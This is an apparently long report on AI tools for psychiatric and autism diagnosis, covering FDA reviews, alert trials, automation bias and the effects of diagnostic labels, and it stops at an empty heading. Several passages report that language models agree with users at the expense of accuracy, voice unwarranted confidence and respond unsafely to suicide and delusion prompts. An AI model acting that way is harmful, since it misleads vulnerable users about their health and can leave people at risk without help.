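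In 2022, EarliTec promoted its autism assessment as giving every child a definite answer. The next major version can instead return a "borderline" result. According to the summary in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment*, scores typically run from −30 to +30. A score of 0 or below is consistent with autism, a score above 3 is not, and a score in between is borderline. The new version also covers children up to 95 months old.

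In children aged 31 to 95 months, EarliPoint's sensitivity is 77% with the borderline band and 64% if borderline scores count as negative. The test identifies the same 155 autistic children either way, but the percentage is higher with the band because the calculation leaves out 43 autistic children with borderline scores. The band does help those children, since they are prompted to get further assessment instead of receiving a wrong negative. However, 65 children without autism also need further assessment when they would otherwise have received a correct negative. This seems worthwhile if the assessments are available.

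These figures again leave out the children about whom the experts were unsure, 252 of the 1,064 in the two studies combined. The summary gives no separate results for such children in the older age group.

EarliTec describes the software's output as "a diagnosis", but FDA rules require both companies to state that their devices are not for use as stand-alone diagnostics. Both devices are therefore diagnosis aids, and their safety depends partly on the clinician. The first clearance limited EarliPoint to specialised developmental centres. The FDA (2025) later removed that limit, based on the original study, and allowed "qualified clinicians" in general to use the device. A clinician who rarely sees autistic toddlers may find it harder than a specialist to recognise a wrong result.

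### The advisers' verdict on self-diagnosing products

At the November 2025 meeting on generative AI, the FDA asked its advisers about products that would need no clinician. The FDA summary describes a hypothetical patient whose doctor has diagnosed major depression. The patient keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software that provides it. The first product is a prescription chatbot for adults in that position. The FDA then asked about three ways the manufacturer might expand it, and the minutes record the advisers' responses.

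| Hypothetical product | Main concerns | Evidence the members wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription therapy for diagnosed depression | Missed signs of self-harm, unsafe advice, performance that changes over time | Trials against more than a waiting list, measures of daily functioning, counts of missed safety events |
| The same therapy over the counter, for people already diagnosed | Use by people without the diagnosis, no clinician to notice deterioration | Results equal to supervised use, a check on the diagnosis, long-term safety data; mild depression only |
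| Over-the-counter diagnosis and treatment of depression | Other illnesses, severity and suicide risk, all of which the software would have to assess | Close agreement with clinicians, validated ways to rule out other causes, extensive randomised trials |
| The same for several conditions involving sadness | More conditions to confuse or miss, and chatbots for poorer patients while others see people | A very high bar, including several kinds of assessment and validated biological or behavioural markers |

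The members ranked the products in that order, from lowest risk to highest. The prescription product is safer partly because the prescribing doctor has already made the diagnosis. Without a doctor, the software has to make it, and the FDA minutes describe the necessary steps as "tasks current AI systems cannot reliably perform". The members wanted any such product to stop or pass the user to a person when its result was uncertain or it detected high risk.

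They also suggested that trials might need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. This is a better test than comparing the device with no care, because it measures what patients lose when no human is involved. The requirement for validated markers is harder to meet. Psychiatry has none in routine use for depression, so the multi-condition product would stay off the market until that changes, however well the software converses.

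For people aged 21 or under, the members expressed strong discomfort with any over-the-counter or autonomous use.

### What the FDA has authorised

In its briefing for the meeting, the FDA stated that none of the more than 1,200 AI devices it had authorised is for mental health uses. Yet the same briefing counts autism as a mental illness and gives autism diagnosis aids as an example of mental health diagnostics. The FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes two autism diagnosis aids, Canvas Dx and EarliPoint, under neurology. At the meeting, Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, made a narrower statement, that none of the authorised devices yet involved *generative* AI for mental health conditions.

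Tarver's narrower statement matches the record, but the broader one is accurate only if autism is not counted as a mental health condition, which contradicts the briefing's own definition. The neurology label may explain the error.

Since the meeting, the FDA has authorised one more version of the autism aid EarliPoint, which it cleared on March 5, 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification* database). It has not authorised a chatbot that diagnoses depression or anything similar. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, checked the agency's list in late September and found no generative AI product for any mental health condition.

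The FDA released a discussion paper in August, although Moen writes that nothing public followed the advisers' meeting. The FDA's announcement (2026) outlines a "competency assessment" for generative AI devices, loosely inspired by how physicians train. A device would first have to pass benchmark tests and then perform well in clinical use. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the level of scrutiny would depend on a device's clinical significance and autonomy, the two things the advisers wanted a common scale to cover. The discussion paper sets no policy, and the comment period closed on October 19.

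### The case for autonomous diagnosis

The main argument for autonomous systems is access. The FDA's hypothetical patient refuses therapy from a person, and many real patients live far from a clinician or can't afford one. Without the software, they may get no help or turn to an untested general chatbot. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, warned the FDA's advisers against rigid prescription-only rules because people already use unregulated language models on a large scale.

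But a safe autonomous product would have to abstain when unsure, which only helps if a clinician is available to take the case. If an over-the-counter depression test abstained as often as Cognoa's aid did, two in three users would need a clinician they couldn't get, and making the test always give an answer would produce more wrong ones. The access argument is therefore strongest for people with clear, mild problems, who also have the least to lose by waiting.

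Consistency is another attraction. In a study cited in EarliTec's 2026 summary, clinicians were fully certain of only 60% of their autism diagnoses. Conventional software always gives the same answer to the same data. Language models can be less consistent. Lin found that reversing the answer letters changed how many people they flagged. A consistent system can also make the same mistake every time, and the advisers worried that a single product would repeat any bias for everyone who used it.

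The evidence on cost comes from treatment, not diagnosis. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told the advisers that self-guided tools for depression and anxiety generally reduce overall spending, while programmes that add human care increase it. A product that also diagnosed its users would treat some people who were not ill, and in the earlier cohort of 10,000 adults, they would outnumber the people it treated correctly. Treating them with an app would be cheap, but they might spend months using the wrong app.

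Waiting for a diagnosis also harms people. A toddler who waits a year for an autism assessment loses a year of early help, and a depressed adult may lose a job. This is a serious argument for autonomous diagnosis, but a service can often help people before anyone has diagnosed them. The hospital in Kingston offered online therapy to everyone on its waiting list, regardless of the software's results. An autonomous diagnosis adds little when the help is low-risk, as it was there.

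Jacobson also cautioned against demanding perfection, and compared these tools with self-driving cars, which are judged against human drivers. The tools should be compared with the clinicians people can see, who may have ten minutes and no psychiatric training. Performance is harder to measure in diagnosis than in driving, because a car crash is usually obvious but a missed case of bipolar disorder may not come to light for years.

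### The case against, and the replies to it

A clinician who suspects depression should rule out other causes. The paralegal's fatigue could come from an underactive thyroid, which her doctor can check with a blood test. Software could include questions about her medicines and alcohol use, and withhold a depression diagnosis until her test results were entered. That would answer much of the objection, since busy doctors sometimes skip these steps. But someone would still have to act on an abnormal result, and the software's diagnosis would depend on her answers about drinking.

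The most urgent objection concerns suicidality. William Agnew and Desmond Ong told the advisers that, in their research, language models gave particularly unsafe responses to prompts about delusions and suicide. Developers can reply that purpose-built systems do better. Therabot, for example, has a classifier that looks for signs of a crisis and offers ways to get help. It improved symptoms in a randomised trial, but people reviewed all the messages during the trial and stepped in when necessary. The trial is therefore good evidence for a supervised chatbot, but it can't show how safe the same software would be without supervision.

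One adviser suggested a single-tap button for emergency help. This is worth having, but it depends on the person in danger pressing it.

The advisers thought that covering more conditions made a product riskier. Jacobson argued that regulation should allow for comorbidity, the presence of more than one disorder, and not tie each product to a single diagnosis, because patients often have several. Both points have merit, but depression-only and multi-condition products differ less than they seem to. A depression-only label limits which treatments the software may start, but it doesn't make the diagnosis easier, because the software must still consider bipolar disorder and anxiety to diagnose depression safely.

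The remaining objection is about accountability. If her doctor misses something, the paralegal knows who was responsible for her care. One adviser, Dr Clarkson, asked whether the developer, the clinician or the patient would be responsible for an AI tool. Jacobson said developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Trister replied that organisations that deploy the tools usually carry the liability now, and suggested insurance-style risk models and indemnities. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen feared that FDA authorisation would itself help companies resist claims from people their products had harmed.

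Legislators could decide who pays for a wrong diagnosis, but a patient diagnosed without a clinician would still have no one to notice the error, so accountability and safety are hard to separate here.

Utah is experimenting with letting an AI system renew certain prescriptions without a doctor, according to a Politico report carried in KFF Health News' *FDA Introduces New Rules For Wearables And AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A renewal repeats a decision that a clinician has already made about a known patient. Success in Utah would therefore provide little evidence about whether AI can make a first psychiatric diagnosis, where there is no earlier decision to rely on.

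### What newer models change

The advisers judged "current AI systems" in November 2025, and language models have improved quickly since then. Some objections will weaken because a better model can ask about past mania without prompting and keep track of a long, confused history. GPT-5.1 already slightly outscored the average clinician in Lenz and colleagues' test, although other people had conducted the interviews.

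The FDA's discussion paper also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions as well as answer questions. An agent with the right permissions could retrieve the paralegal's records, arrange the thyroid test and contact her again a week later. If developers showed that it did this reliably, the objection about other causes would be much weaker.

Better models don't change the base rate, and they can't use information that a patient conceals. They are also hard to evaluate because they change so often. A trial takes months or years, and by the end the company that supplies the underlying model may have replaced it. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA's advisers that evaluating constantly changing systems was nearly impossible with the agency's resources. Abrams wanted manufacturers to study such changes before a product reached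 the market. Jacobson thought developers should test each version themselves and the FDA should audit their methods.

Cognoa's plan for approved changes works because its diagnostic aid has only three possible outputs, so testers can rerun it on the same children and count the answers. A chatbot can produce almost any response, so its developer must first decide which conversations to test. A trial of one version would still be useful, but a product that made diagnoses on its own would also need a fixed set of difficult cases and a rule for withdrawing any update that did worse on them.

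### Chatbots that name a disorder

The advisers' meeting did not cover general chatbots, although Wright told the advisers that many adults and teenagers already use them for psychological support. A user can describe three bad months to a chatbot and get the reply that they sound like depression or ADHD. The FDA has not authorised any chatbot to make diagnoses, and Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, explains that under the agency's guidance, software that gives medical recommendations to patients counts as a device.

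An AI reply that lists possibilities and suggests a doctor's appointment works like a screen, while one that tells users they have ADHD is much closer to an autonomous diagnosis. Such a reply doesn't enter a medical record or start a prescription, so its effect depends on what the user does next. Some users will book an appointment they had put off for years, but others may decide they have their answer and stop looking.

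The quality of the evidence a chatbot receives is a bigger problem than the model's knowledge. In Cognoa's study, the parent, the video analysts and the clinician each answered without seeing the others' answers. A chatbot usually has one informant, who may already have a diagnosis in mind. Someone who has just watched videos about ADHD will tend to describe lost keys and unfinished tasks, and may not mention sleeping four hours a night. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the advisers that language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Becker also noted that they can express high confidence even when a question has no correct answer. Cognoa's aid, by contrast, returned no classification for two-thirds of the children.

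Even good screening questions produce many false positives when a disorder is uncommon. Most people who screen positive on the usual adult ADHD questionnaire don't have the disorder, and the same would be true of people diagnosed by a chatbot that simply asked the same questions and announced the result. Nobody knows how often general chatbots are wrong, because nobody interviews the users afterwards. A company could use its logs to count how often its chatbot names a disorder, but it couldn't tell from them how often the chatbot is right.

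Companies often rely on disclaimers. The psychologist Thomas Hull said that Ash, an app from the company Slingshot AI, repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association pointed out that people often ignore frequent alerts. Another adviser, Tom Maddox, argued that reminders can't overcome automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. He argued that regulators may need to limit what these systems are allowed to do.

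A complete ban on naming disorders would also have drawbacks. A man who tells a chatbot about a week without sleep, huge spending and racing thoughts needs to hear that this could be mania and that he should see someone today. Offering him a breathing exercise instead would be dangerous. The chatbot can give him that warning without claiming to know which disorder he has.

Having a doctor should make the paralegal safer, but that protection could fail if a chatbot tells her that her tiredness is just her anxiety and she believes it. She may not mention the tiredness at her next appointment, and her doctor would have no reason to ask what a chatbot had told her.

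## How clinicians respond to an AI flag

If a diagnosis aid or triage tool assesses the paralegal, her doctor at least sees its conclusion. That protects her only if the doctor responds sensibly, and doctors can trust software too much or too little.

When clinicians trust the software too much, the problem is usually automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides this into errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The doctor would make this error by recording major depression on the software's suggestion after the paralegal had just said that her mood was fine and that she still enjoyed her usual activities. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. A record model that does not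 use family history might not flag the paralegal, whose mother died by suicide, and a doctor reassured by the lack of a flag might never ask her about suicide.

Anchoring is harder to spot because the clinician does assess the patient, but starts from the first suggestion and moves too little from it. A therapist who reads "panic disorder" before a call may treat a racing heart as another sign of panic and not ask about thyroid disease. According to Mircea and colleagues, reports from Limbic Access, the English referral chatbot, list the software's suggested problems before the patient's stated main concern. Their survey asked therapists how easy it was to identify a diagnosis, but anchoring would also make that feel easier, and the survey did not ask whether the diagnosis was right.

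Clinicians can also dismiss an alert without considering it. A hospital doctor who has seen twenty suicide-risk alerts this month, all for patients who turned out to be safe, may close the next one unread. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which physicians overrode about 90% of alerts from decision-support software, often because they were too busy.

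A clinician may also consider correct advice and reject it. Suppose a psychiatrist has treated a man for depression for years, and software correctly suggests bipolar disorder. The psychiatrist disagrees because they have only seen the man when he was low.

Researchers can tell over-reliance from incorrect self-reliance only if they know what the clinician would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares the person's first decision, the advice and the final decision. Over-reliance means abandoning a right answer for wrong advice, and incorrect self-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. If the clinician and the software agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the software. Clinics that show the flag first can't learn what the clinician would have decided without it.

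### The Vanderbilt alert trial

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested how clinicians respond to alerts from Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model. They chose neurology clinics. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, increase suicide risk, but not all of the clinics screened every patient for it. Between August 2022 and February 2023, the clinics had 7,732 appointments. For 596 of them (8%), the model estimated at least a 2% chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days, and the record system randomly assigned each of these appointments to one of two kinds of alert.

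One alert was a pop-up that interrupted the clinician. The other was a passive icon, labelled "elevated suicide risk score", in the panel that summarises the patient's record. Hovering over the icon opened the same pop-up, with the same options.

| | Pop-up | Passive icon |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contain a suicide-risk assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
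| Recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days | 0 | 0 |

The paper reports that the pop-up led to "18-fold higher rates" of decisions to screen, but 18 is the odds ratio. The rate was about 11 times as high, which is still a very large effect.

Even so, clinicians did not act on 58% of the pop-ups. Frequent interruptions can hardly explain this, because the 71 clinicians in the trial saw an average of only about four pop-ups each in six months. If a hospital used the same alert in every department, clinicians would see more pop-ups and might respond to a smaller share of them.

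Clinicians responded to the pop-up by deciding to screen in 121 cases, but in 58 of these the notes contain no assessment. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide, heard a reassuring answer and written nothing down. Others may have put off screening or clicked the option just to clear the screen. Clinicians typed 40 comments into the alerts, and 32 of them concerned whether they had screened the patient or reported a negative result, which lends some support to the first explanation. The pop-up probably prompted between 63 and 121 conversations. With the icon, clinicians documented 11 of their 12 decisions, perhaps because anyone who opens a passive alert already intends to act on it.

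Walsh and colleagues also compared the trial's results with those from the same clinics a year earlier, when clinicians had documented an assessment in 64 of 832 appointments with similar patients, or 8%. The rate with the pop-up was higher, at 22%, but the pop-up may not explain the whole difference, because this comparison was not randomised and the research team had since promoted the trial to staff through seminars and emails.

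The figures may also measure different things. All 74 documented assessments in the trial followed a recorded decision to screen, so none were documented in the other 463 appointments. At the previous year's rate, about 36 of those appointments would have included one. Either the alerts discouraged clinicians from asking on their own initiative, or the trial's total includes only assessments that began with a click. In the second case, the pop-up's 22% is an underestimate and the icon may not have reduced screening.

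The trial shows that a pop-up changes what clinicians do, but not that it prevents harm. Neither arm had any recorded suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions or mental health emergency visits, so there were no outcomes to compare. The trial was also too small to detect a difference in attempts, and it had no group without an alert.

The lack of recorded suicide attempts also raises doubts about the model. Its average predicted risk was just over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Gaps in the hospital's records are unlikely to account for all 19, so the model almost certainly overestimated the risk in these clinics. Some of the clinicians who did not act on the alert may have judged their patients correctly.

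*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial in behavioural health clinics at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually adopts the new method, in random order, so researchers can compare clinics that have switched with those still waiting. The main outcome is the number of suicide attempts, fatal or not, per 1,000 visits. The researchers planned to end enrolment in July 2025 and to count attempts up to 180 days after a visit.

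The clinics in the trial already ask about thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9, but patients who skip that question or deny such thoughts may not be asked again. A flag from the model prompts the clinician to ask them the fuller Columbia questions. Patients who hid suicidal thoughts on the form can hide them again, but may answer differently when a clinician asks in person. A fall in suicide attempts would be much better evidence that these alerts work than an increase in clicks.

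### Right and wrong advice in psychiatric experiments

In a clinic, usually nobody knows at the time whether a flag is correct. Experiments can control this by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

The largest psychiatric example here is *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), in which 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. Each clinician saw 5 cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. An expert panel had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Eight of the recommendations were the panel's top choice, and the other four were poor choices, such as venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease.

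| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician without advice | 0.357 |
| Clinician with right advice | 0.384 |
| Clinician with wrong advice | 0.299 |
| Clinician with advice, all cases | 0.356 |
| Following every recommendation | 0.667 |

Wrong advice made clinicians' choices significantly worse without lowering their confidence, while right advice improved their choices only slightly, which could be due to chance. Overall, clinicians did no better with advice than without it, though they could have nearly doubled their score by following every recommendation. Rejecting good advice lowered their scores far more than accepting bad advice did.

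The clinicians had some reason to be sceptical. The researchers presented each recommendation as the work of a different model, so clinicians could not learn which ones to trust. A psychiatrist may also have good reasons to prefer a drug that the panel did not rank first. But the sceptics did not do better. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it, and greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower scores.

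Some of the resistance may be to the AI label itself. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, showed 83 Canadian psychiatrists and residents summaries and treatment recommendations for a fictional patient with depression. The material was identical, but half of them believed that AI had produced it and half that another psychiatrist had. Participants who thought AI had written the summaries rated them lower regardless of quality. They rated the recommendations lower under the AI label only when the advice was correct. Participants only gave ratings, so the study doesn't show whether they would have rejected the advice for a real patient.

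Inexperienced clinicians may have the opposite problem. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees whether they would refer children for an autism evaluation. Each participant read four real cases, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis.

| Decisions made with the software | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
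|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 11 of 16 correct (69%) | 0 of 4 correct |
| Fully trained clinicians | 9 of 16 correct (56%) | 4 of 6 correct (67%) |

Leroy and colleagues conclude that trainees relied too much on the software, while experienced clinicians were sceptical of it, perhaps excessively. The pattern is plausible, but it is based on only ten decisions in which the software gave wrong advice, and these involved only two children. Overall, participants were right in 57% of cases with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right, so a supervisor could not have used a trainee's confidence to find the mistakes.

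All three experiments used written cases, so the clinicians had no patient to question. A real tool may do better with a real patient. National Health Executive's *Major trial finds that AI tool could transform antidepressant prescribing* reports that PETRUSHKA, a tool from a team led by the University of Oxford, proved effective in a real-world trial. It takes the patient's preferences and possible side effects into account when recommending an antidepressant, and the patient and clinician decide together. A patient worried about weight gain can object to a recommendation that a psychiatrist would have accepted.

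Studies of reliance can also miss benefits. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers focus too much on whether clinicians trust and follow AI, and too little on whether it helps in practice. For example, if a psychiatrist rejects an AI's suggestion of bipolar disorder but, while checking it, discovers that the patient has been taking a relative's stimulants, a study of reliance would count only the rejection.

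### Do explanations reduce errors?

Developers often hope that clinicians will catch the software's mistakes if it gives its reasons. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by presenting advice in four ways: with no explanation, with an uninformative statement that it was based on diagnostic codes, with four relevant facts from the patient's history, and with prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

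None of the explanations made a significant difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the average score was 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the empty statement, 0.262 with the list of facts and 0.327 with the prescribing rules. Only the score with the list of facts was significantly lower than the score with no advice. It was not significantly lower than the score with wrong advice and no explanation, so the experiment doesn't prove that the list did harm, but it gives developers no reason to expect that such a list will protect patients.

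One likely reason is that an explanation can be accurate but leave out the fact that matters most. For example, software might recommend venlafaxine and correctly list a patient's low mood, poor sleep and failed first drug. The clinician would still have to remember that the patient has heart disease, which can make venlafaxine risky.

Leroy and colleagues' software was designed to help by marking the evidence before the clinician decided. The trainees who received wrong suggestions could read every sentence behind them, but they still reached the wrong decision each time. In one case, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not, and four of the six clinicians who used it reached the wrong decision. So did three of the six who read the same notes without the software, which suggests that busy readers miss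 plain statements even without a wrong suggestion. Underlining other sentences probably doesn't help them notice such statements.

General information about a tool may not change physicians' opinions of it much either. Kim and colleagues gave 420 US primary care physicians a longer or shorter description of a fictional AI tool, which advised on prescribing an antidepressant or referring a patient for an ADHD assessment. The longer description affected neither the physicians' confidence nor their view of the tool's effectiveness. The physicians relied more on their own judgement for the prescription than for the referral, which is sensible because a prescription carries more risk. However, only about 4% of the physicians invited took part, and the study measured opinions, not errors.

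### Evidence from other medicine

Studies outside psychiatry can measure the effect of wrong advice more precisely because their cases have clearer right answers. Their results may not carry over to a psychiatric interview, where the clinician can ask follow-up questions.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

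Deferring to an accurate tool can prevent many more errors than it causes. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They corrected 384 mistakes and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted its answer 79% of the time. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, their final answer was right only 32% of the time, so they would have made fewer errors if they had deferred more often.

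*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and primary care doctors on diagnosing ear infections. On its index of automation bias, a score above 1 means that the AI misled people towards the wrong diagnosis. Medical students scored 1.4, and doctors with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9. The experienced doctors were also less likely than the students to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. This pattern is more encouraging than the one Leroy and colleagues found in autism referrals.

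The value of deferring to a tool therefore depends on how often it is right when its result differs from the clinician's judgment. The ear-image software was usually right in such cases. Clinicians need to be willing to overrule a depression screen that flags more healthy people than ill ones.

### What deference does to the cohort of 10,000

In the earlier cohort of 10,000 adults, an independent interview with 90% sensitivity and specificity confirmed 765 of the 850 correct flags and 135 of the 1,350 false ones.

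Suppose the interviewers see the flags and defer to them, so that the interview's specificity falls to 60%. They wrongly confirm depression in 540 of the 1,350 people who don't have it. If they still confirm 765 true cases, the positive predictive value falls from 85% to 59%.

It takes less deference than one might expect to do this much damage. Let d be the share of flags that an interviewer simply accepts, while judging the rest independently:

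specificity of the interview = 0.9 × (1 − d)

sensitivity of the interview = 0.9 + 0.1 × d

Specificity falls to 60% when d is one-third. Sensitivity rises to about 93%, because some of the flags the interviewer accepts without question are correct.

| Flags accepted without judgement | True cases confirmed | False cases confirmed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 765 | 135 | 85.0% |
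| One in three | 793 | 540 | 59.5% |
| All | 850 | 1,350 | 38.6% |

If clinicians accept one flag in three, they find 28 more people with depression but confirm it in 405 more people who don't have it, or about 14 false positives for each extra case. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a clinician confirms a flag.

The 60% figure is an assumption, and the experiments suggest that the real effect could be larger or smaller. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of even very experienced mammogram readers by more than 30 percentage points, but had a much weaker effect on psychiatrists' choice of antidepressant. Interviewers who know that most flags are wrong may also defer to them less.

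When clinicians ignore flags, they miss real cases. If they interviewed flagged people at the rate at which Vanderbilt's doctors responded to the pop-up, 42%, they would see 357 of the 850 people with depression and confirm about 321. At the passive icon's 4%, they would see 34 and confirm about 31. If they ignored flags at random, 85% of the confirmed cases would be real at either rate. A service that monitored only the accuracy of its diagnoses would therefore not detect that, at the 4% rate, it was missing nearly everyone with depression whom the screen had found.

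### Combining a clinician's questions with a model

At Vanderbilt, the record model and patients' answers to nurses' questions predicted suicide attempts better together than either did alone, but their relative accuracy depended on the time frame. Wilimitis and colleagues found that the answers were much better than the record model at predicting attempts within a week, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.73. For attempts within six months, the two were almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.76, and combinations of them reached 0.87 to 0.88. The nurses asked about the past month or the time since the last assessment, so it makes sense that the answers are most informative about the near future.

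The record model added little for patients who seemed to be at greatest risk. The top 5% of scores included 73% of the attempts within 30 days when the researchers used the answers alone, and 70% to 76% when they combined them with the record model. The combination with the highest AUC used the record only for patients who had reported nothing to the nurses, so its advantage over the answers alone came from ranking those patients.

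This result doesn't show that a doctor who sees a risk score will make better predictions. The nurses did not see the model's score, so it could not influence how they asked the questions or recorded the answers. A formula then combined the score and the answers in the same way for every patient. A doctor who sees the alert first has a less independent view and has to decide case by case how much weight to give the alert. The clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment had to decide how much weight to give advice about antidepressants, and the advice did not improve their choices overall.

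A simulation by Lenz and colleagues also kept human and AI judgements separate. Clinicians had rated symptoms in recorded psychiatric interviews, and pairs of them disagreed 35.5% of the time. Using a language model to settle these disagreements was more accurate than choosing one of the two clinicians at random. The models may have helped because they abstained more readily, whereas clinicians tended to see symptoms that were not there. Clinicians don't have to defer to the software, because they give their ratings before the model's answer is used. But the simulation was run after the fact, and the approach needs testing with clinicians who are making real decisions.

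### Loss of skill

These combinations work only if clinicians can still assess a patient without help. A trainee who starts every interview from a list of likely problems gets little practice at finding them through conversation. Years later, the same clinician may not think to ask a withdrawn man whether he hears voices if the software has listed him as depressed.

Maslej and colleagues cite an interview study of an AI tool for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The nurses and doctors interviewed generally liked the tool but feared that colleagues would gradually stop using their own judgement. The psychiatric experiments can't show whether this happens, because clinicians worked through a few written cases and weren't tested again later.

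A service could also lose skills without noticing. The trainees in Leroy and colleagues' study made the right decision in 65% of cases without the software. A clinic whose trainees always use the software has no measure of their accuracy without it, so it would not see that accuracy fall.

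## What a diagnostic label does to the person who receives it

Patients respond to flags too, and some learn the result before any clinician does. Suppose the paralegal's score of 14 is a false positive. She is anxious and short of sleep, but a skilled interviewer would find no depression. Her clinic's software sends her a message that she has depression, and six months later she meets the criteria for it. The software may have picked up an early sign, she may have become depressed for an unrelated reason, or the message may have helped to make her depressed.

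### When a flag makes itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that makes people act in ways that bring it about. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, gives a broader account with four conditions:

1. **Credibility.** Someone treats the prediction as true enough to act on. A family may trust a doctor's authority, and a doctor may accept a monitor's reading by default.
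2. **Use.** Someone acts on it, if only by starting to expect the outcome.
3. **Sensitivity.** The thing predicted can change in response to that use.
4. **Realisation.** The prediction comes true because of the way people used it.

Mertens's main example is a coma patient. Doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Mertens calls the prediction operative if the patient would have died anyway, because it changed only how the patient died. The prediction is transformative if the patient would have recovered, because it changed the outcome. In both cases, the doctors see a patient die as predicted.

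A diagnosis describes the present, but Mertens counts it as a prediction because it asserts something uncertain that people then rely on. The paralegal's false flag could meet all four conditions. She believes it because it comes from her clinic. She acts on it by cancelling a weekend away so that she can rest. Her mood is sensitive to that change because seeing friends helped keep it up. If she becomes depressed as a result, the flag has come true.

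Whether it was transformative depends on what would have happened if she had never seen it.

| A later interview finds | No depression if she had not seen the flag | Depression if she had not seen the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Depression after the flag | Transformative: the flag caused the depression | Operative, if the flag changed how the depression came about |
| No depression after the flag | The flag made no difference to the outcome | Self-defeating: the flag led to help that prevented the depression |

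The bottom right cell is usually the goal of medical testing. Mertens gives the example of a woman who learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, and has her breast tissue removed to prevent the cancer.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without being told their screening result. A trial can randomly choose who is told, but the difference in depression rates equals the share of people who become depressed because they were told (the transformative share) minus the share who avoid depression because they were told (the self-defeating share). If telling people their result made 5 in 100 depressed and prevented depression in 5 others, the trial would find no difference between the groups.

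Mertens also separates two kinds of sensitivity, with the example of a patient with a hernia who takes a sugar pill and feels better. The hernia may be gone, which is a change of substance, or it may still be there but bother the patient less, which is a change of interpretation. A doctor can find out which by examining the patient again. The two are harder to separate in depression because the reference standard is an interview, which relies on the patient's own account. If the paralegal starts to describe her tired evenings as a loss of interest, her score could rise with no other change in her life.

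### Labelling theory and the looping effect

Sociologists have argued since the 1960s about how much a diagnostic label affects the person who receives it. *Label matters* (Kulwicka, Rusowicz and Gasiorowska, 2025) summarises the labelling theory of mental illness, which the sociologist Thomas Scheff developed. According to the theory, other people treat the labelled person according to their shared idea of mental illness, and the person takes on that role and builds an identity around it. After heavy criticism, a modified version of the theory concentrated on the harm done by stigma and rejection.

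The philosopher Ian Hacking described a further step, the looping effect, in which people change in response to being classified and their changes then alter what the classification means. For example, if many mildly distractible people come to believe they have ADHD and describe their lives to doctors in those terms, doctors may broaden their idea of ADHD, so that the next mild case fits it more easily.

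Some evidence supports part of this loop. *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people with broader concepts of mental disorder were more likely to diagnose themselves, even after the researchers accounted for distress and impairment. But such a loop would take years and involve a whole society, so a trial that follows individuals for six months could not detect it.

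### How people reinterpret themselves

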